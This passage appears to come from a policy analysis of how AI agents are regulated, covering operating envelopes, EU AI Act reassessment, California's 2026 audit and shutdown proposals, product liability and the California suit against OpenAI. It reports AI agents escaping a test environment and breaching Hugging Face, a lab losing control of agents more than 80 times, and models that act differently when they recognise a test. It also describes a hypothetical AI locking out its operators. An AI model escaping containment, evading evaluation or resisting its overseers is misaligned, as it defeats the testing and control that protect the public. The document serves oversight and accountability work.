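possible sequences. At 1,000 tests a second, trying each one once would take more than 300 years, and the count ignores differences in what the agent reads and writes. Testers can of course take a sample, as they do with other software. The difficulty is that a sample says little about rare sequences unlike those in it, and these are where an unforeseen failure is likely to be. Thorough testing of many-step behaviour is also too expensive for most deployers, according to the paper.

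Mitchell and colleagues conclude that people must judge an agent's actions while it is running, but most of their paper explains why people currently do this badly. Users who face one approval request after another stop paying attention to what they approve, and long reliance on automation weakens the skills an overseer needs. They propose remedies including deliberate pauses at important decisions, staff rotation and training to recognise fatigue. They therefore show that testing is not enough, but give no reason to think that a tired employee with a stop button will catch what testing misses.

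### Testing a narrow envelope

The coverage objection is much weaker if the agent can do less. Suppose the recruitment agent can take only five actions: read an application, rank it, ask a question from an approved list, propose an interview time, or pass the case to an employee. If it is limited to at most four actions per candidate, there are 5 + 5² + 5³ + 5⁴ = 780 possible sequences. A provider can test all of them, with many different applications for each.

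The provider can also test the limit separately from the agent. If only an employee's account can send rejections, testers can try to send one from the agent's account by every route they can think of and confirm that the mail server refuses. Because the refusal does not depend on the agent's reasoning, it holds for any sequence of steps that ends in the same request. The provider then no longer has to predict the agent's behaviour to show that the agent cannot cause this particular harm.

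Such tests fit the Act fairly well. The intended purpose includes the "specific context and conditions of use", so a provider can specify there that the agent is limited to the five actions, and assess it within that limit. The reply is also consistent with what Gardhouse and colleagues concede about easily specified tasks, because limiting an agent to a narrow set of actions makes its task easier to specify.

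Testers have to attack the envelope's boundary as well as check that it works in normal use, because the agents that reached Hugging Face got out through an installation service that their developers had allowed. Tests of the boundary also don't cover bad behaviour inside it. The agent could rank women unfairly without attempting a forbidden action, so the provider would still need the accuracy test, broken down by group, to detect the bias. As with any withheld permission, some customers may find the narrower version not worth buying.

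### How an update reopens the assessment

A conformity assessment covers the system as it was when the provider assessed it. If the provider makes a "substantial modification", Article 43 requires a new assessment. In the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, this means a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

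A new colour scheme for the recruitment agent would not be a substantial modification. Allowing the agent to send rejections without an employee's involvement almost certainly would be, unless the original assessment had provided for it, because the analysis of risk and oversight was based on a person making that decision. Replacing the underlying language model is harder to classify, because the agent may have the same purpose and the same five actions but rank candidates differently.

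The exception for planned changes can handle this well. The provider might state in its original file that it will replace the model every six months, if the new one passes the same tests with results at least as good for every group. But a provider could describe its future changes so broadly that almost nothing would reopen the assessment. For a recruitment tool, the provider initially decides which changes are substantial. Boeing made a similar decision in 2016, when it quadrupled the movement MCAS could command and kept the old hazard rating.

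Companies other than the provider can also change an agent. A model supplier may release a new version, so the amended Act requires a written agreement between the supplier and the provider of a high-risk system, giving the provider the information and technical access it needs to comply. If an employer adapts a general office agent to screen applicants, the employer takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then share its documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

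An agent that stores memories of past cases may gradually behave differently even though nobody has released new software. Nannini and colleagues say the line between expected adaptation and substantial modification is particularly hard to draw for agents. A provider could partly address this by rerunning the original tests every month and treating any result outside a stated range as a reason to reassess. Authorities could also make the line easier to enforce by listing changes that always require reassessment, such as a new tool, a higher spending limit or the removal of a human approval step.

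## Independent testing with a state shutdown power: California's 2026 plan

Recommendations that California Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November 2026 would have independent auditors test AI models against state standards, whereas the EU AI Act mostly leaves testing to providers. They would also let the state order a shutdown if a developer refused to contain a dangerous model. The shutdown power is still only a proposal. Two statutes from September 2026 set rules for AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one.

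### What is law and what is proposed

California's current rules for the most capable ("frontier") models come from SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the Attorney General can seek civil penalties, according to the California Legislature's text of the bill. The public cannot obtain the incident reports through a records request. An earlier version would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), but the final act dropped that requirement.

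Newsom signed the two auditing laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide who qualifies as an "independent verification organisation", an auditor with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets rules for their independence. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly allows developers not to use an auditor. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, also calls the framework voluntary in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

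Nine days later, the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the agency earlier deadlines for both laws. It also directed the agency to consult experts on four further ideas: placing auditors inside AI companies, having them verify the companies' safety documents, requiring a "kill switch" that an auditor checks continually, and widening the definition of a reportable incident to cover loss of control. That work led to the November recommendations.

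| Measure | Status | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: safety frameworks and incident reports | Law | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| SB 813: criteria for expert auditors | Law, but audits are voluntary | Due by 1 January 2028; the order says 1 May 2027 |
| AB 1405: registry of auditors | Law | Due by 1 January 2029; the order says 1 December 2027 |
| Compulsory testing, 48-hour incident reports, shutdown duty and state shutdown power | Recommended | No bill yet |

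The order did not bring forward AB 1405's ban on unregistered auditors, which begins on 1 January 2029, so for 13 months an auditor could sell audits without registering.

Legislators cannot introduce new bills until they return to Sacramento on 7 December, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to work quickly with legislators on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, wants Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

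Congress could still override much of the plan. The proposed FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding requirements for outside audits and incident reporting, two of the plan's main parts. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum that states can exceed.

### From a training run to a shutdown order

Under the full plan, a California company training a large new model would first have to meet baseline standards set by the state. SB 813 does not set these standards. An earlier version would have created a commission to write two levels of safety standards, but the enacted law only requires the agency to set criteria for auditors, and each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. Without a common standard, one auditor could approve a model that another would reject.

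The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says a licensed auditor would test the model during training, before release and while customers use it. Testing during training improves on a check at release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were mainly running on an unreleased model, so a release check would have come too late.

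The company would also have to demonstrate that it can shut the model down. Much would depend on the scale of the demonstration. If the model runs on 10,000 servers and the stop command fails on one server in 1,000, about ten servers will keep running after a shutdown. A drill on 100 servers would probably miss the problem, because the chance that every server stops is

> 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

assuming the failures are independent. Nine such drills in ten would look perfect. A useful demonstration would therefore have to cover the whole system, or at least a large part of it, including the copies that the company's own staff use. The company would also need somewhere to move essential customers during the drill.

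A company would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of the current 15 days. Such a deadline normally starts when the company discovers the incident, so it does not help with incidents the company has not noticed or has not recognised as serious. The recommendations would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which could help the state learn of incidents that a company has missed or concealed.

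The state could order an immediate shutdown if the company refused to contain the model. The order would come only after the company or an outsider had reported the danger and the company had declined to act, so it would be too slow to interrupt an attack that takes minutes. It is meant for a company that keeps training or selling a model after learning that it is dangerous, perhaps because it would lose customers by shutting the model down.

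The order also cannot work without the earlier steps. Officials cannot shut the model down themselves, so they must rely on the company's mechanism. The duty to demonstrate shutdown would give officials some evidence that the mechanism works before they need it.

Another recommendation is for the state to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input, and to require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Such a cap resembles an operating envelope for the developer. Computing power is easy to measure, but it is much harder to distinguish a model that helps researchers from one that designs its successor, particularly when models already write much of a laboratory's code.

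### Who pays and assigns the auditors

Under SB 813, a developer can choose its auditor and pay it at reasonable market rates. The payment cannot depend on the result. That rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but the auditor may still hope to be hired again.

Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, described this problem at a California Senate hearing in October. Saurous said auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, Lost Coast Outpost reported. The pressure is likely to be strong because there are few frontier developers. An auditor with three clients that pay it equally would lose a third of its income if one left.

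One recommendation is that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors. A developer could then no longer reward a lenient auditor or drop a strict one. Developers could still answer questions slowly or limit what auditors see, so the state would also have to guarantee access. Officials would need enough expertise to match auditors with models, since an organisation good at testing for biological weapons risks may know little about cyberattacks.

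In a policy framework that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length, Anthropic suggests government or pooled funding so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer. Evaluators would get the developer's unredacted risk report and its most capable models, and would be largely free to publish criticism. Pooled funding would work well with state assignment, because the developer would then control neither the evaluator's payment nor its selection.

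California's recommendations also include a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to fund CalCompute, a public computing service. If a developer could choose between a short audit and a thorough one, the surcharge would widen the price difference between them. A charge based on the developer's revenue would avoid this problem.

AB 1405 addresses some other conflicts of interest by barring registered auditors from reviewing their own work or assigning an audit to someone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. An early version also barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) forbids individuals only from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, so a member of the audit team could apply the day after it ends.

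Under AB 1405, the auditor must give the company a report that lists deficiencies, possible remedies and anything the auditor could not examine. The law does not require either of them to publish the report or send it to the state. Illinois legislators went further in May 2026, when they passed SB 315. It requires annual outside audits of large frontier developers, gives state officials access to the reports and makes developers publish summaries.

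These rules also apply only to a "covered AI audit", which examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. An independent test of whether a model can hack a bank may well fall outside that definition. The November plan would need a broader definition, because its testing is meant to find dangerous behaviour as well as missing paperwork.

It would also need more auditors. In a letter opposing AB 1405, technology trade associations described the AI auditing field as "virtually non-existent", without settled standards or enough resources for complex audits. That is a fair objection to requiring audits immediately, but also a reason to start building the profession. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told MLex (2026) that California's two laws were a first step toward building the infrastructure for later audit requirements.

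### The legal protection that SB 813 lost

SB 813 originally offered developers a benefit in exchange for an audit. Legislators weakened that offer and then removed it, according to the bill versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

1. In the first AI version, private bodies designated by the Attorney General would certify models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the developer could use the certificate as an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if the injured person proves the rest of the case.
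2. The next version replaced this with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had used reasonable care. The injured person could still win with enough evidence of carelessness, for example that the developer had ignored a fault discovered after certification.
3. The enacted law contains neither protection. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

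The argument for the original exchange was that companies rarely volunteer for demanding inspections, and that protection from lawsuits would give them a reason to do so and to make the changes a certifier asked for. Certifiers would also have had to withdraw certificates from models that no longer met their requirements.

But the exchange had a serious flaw. Developers would have chosen among private certifiers, and an easy certificate would have given the same protection as a demanding one. That would have given certifiers a reason to compete on leniency, although the Attorney General could have declined to renew the worst of them after three years. A certificate also describes a model as it was when tested, and the harm may come from a fault that nobody tested for. The 737 MAX had passed certification too, and a defence like this would have left the victims' families to bear the consequences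 of the certifier's mistake.

The enacted rule is fairer to victims but gives developers little reason to volunteer for an audit. A good audit may help a developer in court, but a report that lists an uncorrected fault may help the person suing it, so a cautious lawyer could reasonably advise against commissioning one. This is a good argument for the November proposal to make testing compulsory, since developers could no longer avoid a damaging record by declining the audit.

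### Models that recognise a test

An independent auditor can still get a misleading result if the model behaves differently during the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and warned that dangerous capabilities could so go undetected before release.

A small example shows the effect on a pass mark. Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 5% of tasks that it treats as real and in none that it suspects are tests. If it suspects a test in 80% of the auditor's trials, the auditor will observe a rate of

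> 0.2 × 5% = 1%

The model would pass a state standard that allows 2%, although its rate in ordinary use could be as high as 5%. More trials would not fix this, because they would only measure the 1% test rate more precisely.

A failed test is good evidence of a problem, because the model misbehaved even if it had identified the situation as a possible test. A pass is weaker evidence, especially of the model's willingness to follow rules. Auditors can make a pass more reliable by using records of real work and by continuing to examine the model after release, as California's plan would have them do. They can also test limits outside the model, such as a server's isolation from the internet, which works the same way during a test and in normal use if it has no holes.

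The shutdown demonstration has the same advantage if it cuts off the model's computing power from outside. It would be much weaker evidence if the company asked the model to stop and the model complied.

### The June order against Anthropic's models

The Commerce Department's June 2026 export controls on two Anthropic models show how a state shutdown differs from an operator's stop button. According to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026), the department's letter barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models, and the controls lasted nearly three weeks, until Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

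The department issued its order because of what people might do with the models if they remained available, so the intervention-time objection hardly applies to it. The decision was slow by an operator's standards, but it affected every customer at once.

The order also affected more people than it targeted. It was aimed only at foreign nationals, but it cut off everyone because the company had no nationality check. If Anthropic had needed its foreign engineers to repair the safeguards, the order could have delayed the repair. A state that knew beforehand which controls a company had could write a narrower order, such as one that disables a single capability or suspends certain accounts. California's requirement for a verified containment plan could provide that information.

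Cody thinks the reversal showed how hard it is to sustain such a restriction while comparable capabilities are available elsewhere. California would face the same limit. A state shutdown order could bind companies in California, which has 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies according to the executive order, but it could not stop a foreign competitor or recall a model that people have already downloaded. A shutdown can still be worthwhile if the danger comes from a fault in one model, but it is less effective against a capability that several models share.

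The order's legal basis was also a problem. The Commerce Department used export controls, and no dedicated law set out when the government may withdraw an AI model. Brian Egan (2026), a former State Department legal adviser, examines the "unprecedented" controls in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. In *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Hendrix (2026) argues that the episode shows the need for a more stable regulatory system. The government has since written a framework for testing models but has not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result de facto licensing and notes that outsiders do not know which models it covers.

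Such a broad power can also become a bargaining tool. In October, the Pentagon official Emil Michael argued that export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He also ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon after their falling-out over the use of its models. His remarks explain why a company might fear that an official with a shutdown power would use it to settle a different dispute, though they do not prove that anyone used the June order as punishment.

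### Objections and replies

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that kill-switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who can trigger the switch, what it shuts off and when its use is justified. Shutting down "a model" could mean blocking public access, ending the developer's internal use, stopping a training run or deleting the model's files. Blocking public access would not have stopped the agents that reached Hugging Face, because they were running inside OpenAI. Deleting the files would be the most thorough option, but it would also destroy evidence that investigators need.

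Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the California plan's detailed guidance on emergency shutdown powers, according to Newsroom America. The Legislature would still have to turn that guidance into a definition of an emergency that a company can apply and a judge can review. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* adds that a legal power is of little use if nobody has tested the shutdown procedure.

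A University of Florida author and co-writers object more broadly in the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*. They imagine an AI system that has disabled air traffic control and locked out its operators by changing the passwords on its own servers. They argue that a kill switch would not solve this and would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. They say lawmakers should instead require rigorous testing, secure design and resilience, meaning the ability to keep essential services running when a system fails.

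If hospitals and power companies depended on a model, a criminal who captured its kill switch or an official who used it carelessly could disrupt all of them at once. The locked-out operators are a weaker argument against the California plan. Their case shows that a switch is badly designed if it relies on the same passwords as the model, and a realistic demonstration with an independent auditor should reveal that flaw before an emergency.

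California can combine a shutdown power with the alternatives in the article. Its plan already includes compulsory testing. Resilience would also make a shutdown safer. If a model's most important customers had a backup, officials could stop the model with less hesitation.

Supporters mainly point to the current lack of outside control. Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who advised on the plan, said the cafeteria at a frontier AI company gets more oversight than its models do. Becerra said that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety". Both remarks support independent testing more than a shutdown power, since an auditor can check a company's work without being able to close it down. But if an auditor finds a serious danger and the company won't act on it, someone else needs to be able to, and publicity may be too slow or too weak.

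A bill could answer much of the criticism by limiting the power. The following terms are an illustration, not part of the recommendations:

The state may order a shutdown only if it has specific evidence of an imminent risk of death or major damage and the developer has failed to contain the risk. The order must use the mildest measure that the developer has shown to be effective. It expires after 72 hours unless a court extends it.

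The expiry would give a company a quick route to a judge without letting it delay an urgent order. In June, it would have forced the government to defend or narrow its restriction within three days instead of nearly three weeks. The terms would help less when evidence of danger is ambiguous, as test results often are, and officials would sometimes wait too long.

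## Strict liability: the EU product liability directive and the suit against OpenAI

Strict liability makes a firm pay for harm whether or not it was careless. It can control a fast AI system only through what the firm does beforehand. EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a strict liability law that covers software. California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, by contrast, seeks to change how the company works and does not ask for compensation.

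### How paying for harm can prevent it

Suppose the purchasing agent has a fault with a 2% chance each year of costing customers $1 million in total. A payment limit would prevent the loss and costs the seller $5,000 a year. A seller that never pays for such losses saves money by leaving the limit out. A seller that always pays expects to lose

> 2% × $1 million = $20,000

a year, so it gains $15,000 by adding the limit. No official has to know that payment limits exist, which is why people who want to regulate results often favour liability. But the seller must estimate the risk sensibly and expect to lose in court, and it must have the money to pay.

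The law offers several grounds for making a firm pay. In each case the injured person must also show harm and its cause.

| Ground | What else the injured person must show | If the firm took all reasonable care |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The firm was careless | It pays nothing |
| Product liability | The product was defective | It can still have to pay |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | The firm carried on the activity | It still pays |

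Under negligence, a careful firm pays nothing for accidents that happen despite its care. It could run twice as many agents and cause twice as many of these accidents without owing more. Liability for an abnormally dangerous activity makes the firm pay for these accidents too.

Porcaro (2026), who teaches law at Duke, argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* that American law should put advanced AI in this last category. He compares it to blasting with dynamite, where debris may land somewhere unexpected however careful the crew is. Judges and juries would then no longer need to interpret the latest research to decide what reasonable care was. He concedes that the category has traditionally covered risks of injury and property damage more than financial loss or stolen data.

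The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American law that judges often follow, also excludes activities "of common usage", such as driving, even if they are dangerous. Office work with a chatbot would probably fall outside the category for the same reason. Testing how well a model can hack, with its safeguards reduced, is much more likely to fall within it.

In many American states, even under strict product liability, a claimant who challenges a product's design must show that a safer design was feasible. The National Law Review describes doubts about whether this test can be applied to language models, because developers often cannot trace an output to a particular piece of programming. The difficulty is smaller for AI agents, because a safer design can include controls outside the model. For example, if the firm could have set a payment limit there, a claimant need not explain why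 the model tried to pay a fraudster.

### What the EU directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. It treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for it.

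As first published, the directive applied to products sold after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 law continued to cover products sold before that date. A product first sold on 9 December would have fallen under neither law. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap in May by changing "after 9 December" to "after 8 December".

Only people can claim, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage.

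| Harm from a defective AI system | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A driverless car injures a pedestrian | Yes |
| A chatbot causes a medically recognised psychological illness | Probably, though the directive does not treat information itself as a product |
| A personal agent deletes family photographs | Yes, if recovering them costs money |
| The purchasing agent buys $60,000 of unwanted supplies | No, because the victim is a company and the loss is purely financial |
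| The recruitment tool ranks women unfairly | No, because discrimination alone is not covered |
| An agent leaks private messages | No, this is a matter for data-protection law |

The directive therefore doesn't cover most of the harms that an agent could do in an office, although other laws may. Hugging Face could not have used it either, because it is a company. The breach also mainly involved an unreleased model, and the directive covers only products that a firm has put on the EU market or into use there.

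### A claim over deleted photographs

Suppose a woman pays for an AI agent to organise her files, and it deletes twelve years of family photographs. A specialist charges her €2,000 to recover them. Her claim would go roughly as follows.

1. She presents enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs, in a form she can understand.
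2. She has to prove that the agent was defective. The court presumes this if the provider withholds the evidence, if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
3. She also has to prove that the defect caused the loss. The court presumes this if such a defect typically leads to such a loss.
4. If technical complexity still makes either point excessively difficult to prove, she needs to show only that it is likely. She does not have to explain how the model works.

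The provider can try to rebut every presumption. The woman may not need the last one, since an agent that deletes photographs when asked to sort them has arguably malfunctioned in an obvious way.

If the defect lay in a language model the provider had bought from another company, she could claim the full amount from either of them. The provider would also owe the full amount if a stranger had exploited a weakness that made the agent defective, for example by hiding instructions in a document. The court could reduce her compensation if she had carelessly ignored an update that would have prevented the loss. A contract cannot limit the provider's liability towards her, and national law cannot cap it. She normally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and her right to compensation usually ends ten years after the product went on sale.

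### Why "strict" liability still requires a defect

The photograph claim still depends on whether the agent was defective. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, including some careless use, and any ability it has to keep learning. A warning that the agent may delete files would not make an otherwise defective agent safe.

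Suppose the agent wrongly deletes one file in 100,000, while a careful human assistant would delete one in 10,000. The agent is ten times as reliable, but if it handles a million files a day across all its customers, it still wrongly deletes ten. A court could find the agent safe by comparing it with the human assistant, or defective by comparing it with an agent that first moves files to a recoverable folder. The directive does not specify which comparison to use, although it says that a product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

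The court therefore has to decide after the event what safe performance was, and the legislature has given it no figure to apply. Coglianese and Crum object to rules about results because regulators cannot define the right outcomes in advance. That objection is less serious here because the judge knows which failure occurred, but the firm had to design its product without knowing how the judge would define safe performance.

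Once the AI Act's requirements apply, a court could presume that a high-risk system without the stop function in Article 14 is defective, if the requirement was meant to prevent the damage that occurred. A provider might still escape that presumption by showing that its system has a stop button, even a useless one. Another provision of the directive is more promising. Under it, courts judge a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, partly by whether it does so. A firm that sells an emergency stop for household robots could be liable if the stop works too slowly to prevent an injury. Such liability would penalise nominal control directly, but only after someone was hurt.

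One defence frees the provider from liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under its control. The firm's own knowledge is irrelevant. With AI, this defence depends largely on how a court describes the defect. Perhaps no one could have predicted that a particular folder name would make the agent delete everything in the folder. But the defence fails if the defect is the lack of a way to recover the folder, because everyone in the field knows that agents make unpredictable mistakes. The directive's preamble favours the injured person, since it says a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm. Member states may abolish this defence for particular types of product.

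If a provider's own software update introduces a fault, the provider cannot escape liability by proving that the agent was safe when first sold. Certification is not a defence either; California considered such a defence in SB 813 but dropped it. Compliance with the law is a defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect.

### The AI liability proposal the EU withdrew

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. National law would still have required the injured person to show that someone was careless. But courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output.

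The Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme on 11 February 2025, and no successor is planned, according to Bauer. This matters most for the harms that the product liability directive leaves out. The company with $60,000 of unwanted supplies has to rely on its contract or on national law, whose rules on evidence vary and may not help it with a complex system.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face breach

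California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as clean air or a usable road. Bonta argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing endangers anyone who uses a connected computer, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's experiments.

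The complaint calls the breach "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its controls. It also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta is seeking civil penalties and a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with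 Bonta's office. The complaint, however, says the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

Bonta argues that OpenAI knew of a danger and neglected it. He is not asking OpenAI to compensate Hugging Face or arguing that it should pay however careful it was, so this is not a strict-liability claim for damages. Florida's suit over ChatGPT is closer to the designs that critics of stop buttons propose. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists strict liability, negligence and public nuisance among the suit's grounds, and damages among the remedies.

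A nuisance order could still control a system more directly than damages would. A judge could require particular forms of isolation and monitoring, which would set operating limits for one company's tests. But OpenAI has already cut its frontier training off from the live internet and built a 35-second halt, so the judge would need to find a danger that remains despite these measures.

California has used nuisance law against an industry before. In 2017, a state appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in older homes because they or their predecessors had promoted it for indoor use knowing it was hazardous. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019. The paint was still on the walls, whereas the Hugging Face breach ended in July, so Bonta will probably have to show a continuing danger. That may be why the complaint emphasizes later incidents and OpenAI's alleged secrecy.

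### The defence that AB 316 removes

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred companies from arguing that they aren't liable because their AI system acted on its own. The law applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the system, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. Its author called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

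The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right. If the purchasing agent sends money to a fraudster, the seller of the agent cannot defend itself by saying the agent chose to pay. The seller can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the payment, that something else caused the loss, or that the customer was partly at fault for removing the spending cap. The customer still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other ground for the claim. AB 316 therefore stops a firm from shifting the blame to its software but does not make the firm strictly liable.

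Preventing a firm from blaming its agent might have more effect outside court. It gives the firm a better reason to keep records of who set the agent's limits and who approved its actions, because the court will examine those people's decisions.

### When the harm exceeds the firm's worth

Even perfect liability rules fail if the firm cannot pay. The following figures are an illustration. A company's AI system has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 billion in harm, so the expected harm is

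> $10 billion ÷ 1,000 = $10 million

A precaution that costs $5 million would remove the risk. It is clearly worthwhile for society. But if the company is worth only $1 billion, that is the most it can lose, and its own expected loss is

> $1 billion ÷ 1,000 = $1 million

An owner who cares only about money would refuse to spend $5 million to save $1 million.

| What the company is worth | Its expected loss | Does the $5 million precaution pay? |
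|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50,000 | No |
| $1 billion | $1 million | No |
| $5 billion | $5 million | It breaks even |
| $10 billion or more | $10 million | Yes |

The table assumes that victims always win. If they could prove their case only half the time, even a company worth $10 billion would expect to lose just $5 million and would have no financial reason to prefer the precaution. Bauer cites Shavell and Summers, who established in the 1980s that a firm's liability is limited to what it can pay, whatever the court awards. The EU directive bans caps on liability, but bankruptcy still limits how much a firm pays.

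The first row of the table also suggests that a wealthy company could avoid liability by putting its most dangerous work into a subsidiary with $50 million in assets. If the parent does not have to pay the subsidiary's debts, the group's expected loss falls from as much as $10 million to $50,000, even though the danger is the same.

### What happened with polluters and builders

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Pat Akey and Ian Appel, 2021) tests whether companies respond to this kind of protection. In 1998, the US Supreme Court made it harder to charge a parent company for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution, except in parts of the country that already had a similar rule. The study compares subsidiaries whose parents gained protection with those whose parents did not, before and after the decision. Toxic emissions from the first group rose by 5% to 9% relative to the second.

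The increase seems to have come from lower investment in pollution control, since production did not rise to match. This is good evidence that companies take fewer precautions when somebody else will bear the cost. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect would be for AI. Factories release pollution every year, so their owners can see what control equipment achieves, while a firm deciding whether to prevent a 1-in-1,000 disaster may never find out whether it chose well.

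New Zealand's leaky buildings show that harm can appear slowly. The Building Act of 1991 introduced a performance-based building code, which required walls to keep water out but let builders choose how. Over the following years, builders put up many homes with cladding that let water in and trapped it against untreated timber, which rotted. In 2009, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated the number of affected homes at about 42,000 and the cost at NZ$11.3 billion, or roughly NZ$270,000 per home.

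Owners could sue for negligence, but many of the companies that had built the homes no longer existed. Some developers had set up a company for a single project and closed it afterwards. Under New Zealand law, each party at fault could be liable for the whole sum, so local councils, which had inspected and approved many of the buildings, often paid the missing builders' share. From 2011, the government and participating councils each offered to pay a quarter of agreed repair costs, and owners who accepted had to pay the other half.

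Poor inspection and weak technical guidance also contributed, so the episode does not show that performance-based rules always fail. But a rule that lets a firm choose its methods relies heavily on the firm still existing when it has to answer for the result. An AI company that sells an agent for three years and then closes could leave its customers in the same position, especially if the harm is hard to notice, such as slow corruption of their records.

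The EU directive lets injured people make claims against some other companies, including the importer of a foreign product. Where nobody can pay, member states may choose to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money.

### Compulsory insurance and AI exclusions

A law could require the company worth $1 billion to carry insurance for the other $9 billion. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be

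> $9 billion ÷ 1,000 = $9 million

a year, treating the 1-in-1,000 chance as annual. Together with the $1 million that the company already stands to lose, its expected cost would match the expected harm. If the insurer dropped the premium once the company took the $5 million precaution, the precaution would pay for itself.

The insurer has to check that the company took the precaution, because if the premium is the same either way, the company has no reason to spend the money. Bauer similarly argues that when an insurer backs a provider's promises without monitoring the provider, the cover is no evidence of the provider's quality. Inspection by insurers would resemble California's proposed audits, with the advantage that a lenient insurer would lose its own money.

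American nuclear operators already work under such a system. They must carry private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all of them contribute to a shared fund, up to a legal limit. The limit is a weakness because it leaves victims or taxpayers to bear the largest losses.

For AI, the insurance market is partly moving the other way. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add new generative AI exclusions to ordinary business liability policies. Bauer's analysis assumes that a provider subject to such an exclusion has only its own capital to pay claims. Insurers have reason to be cautious because they have few past losses from which to calculate a premium, and because thousands of customers may use the same model, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once.

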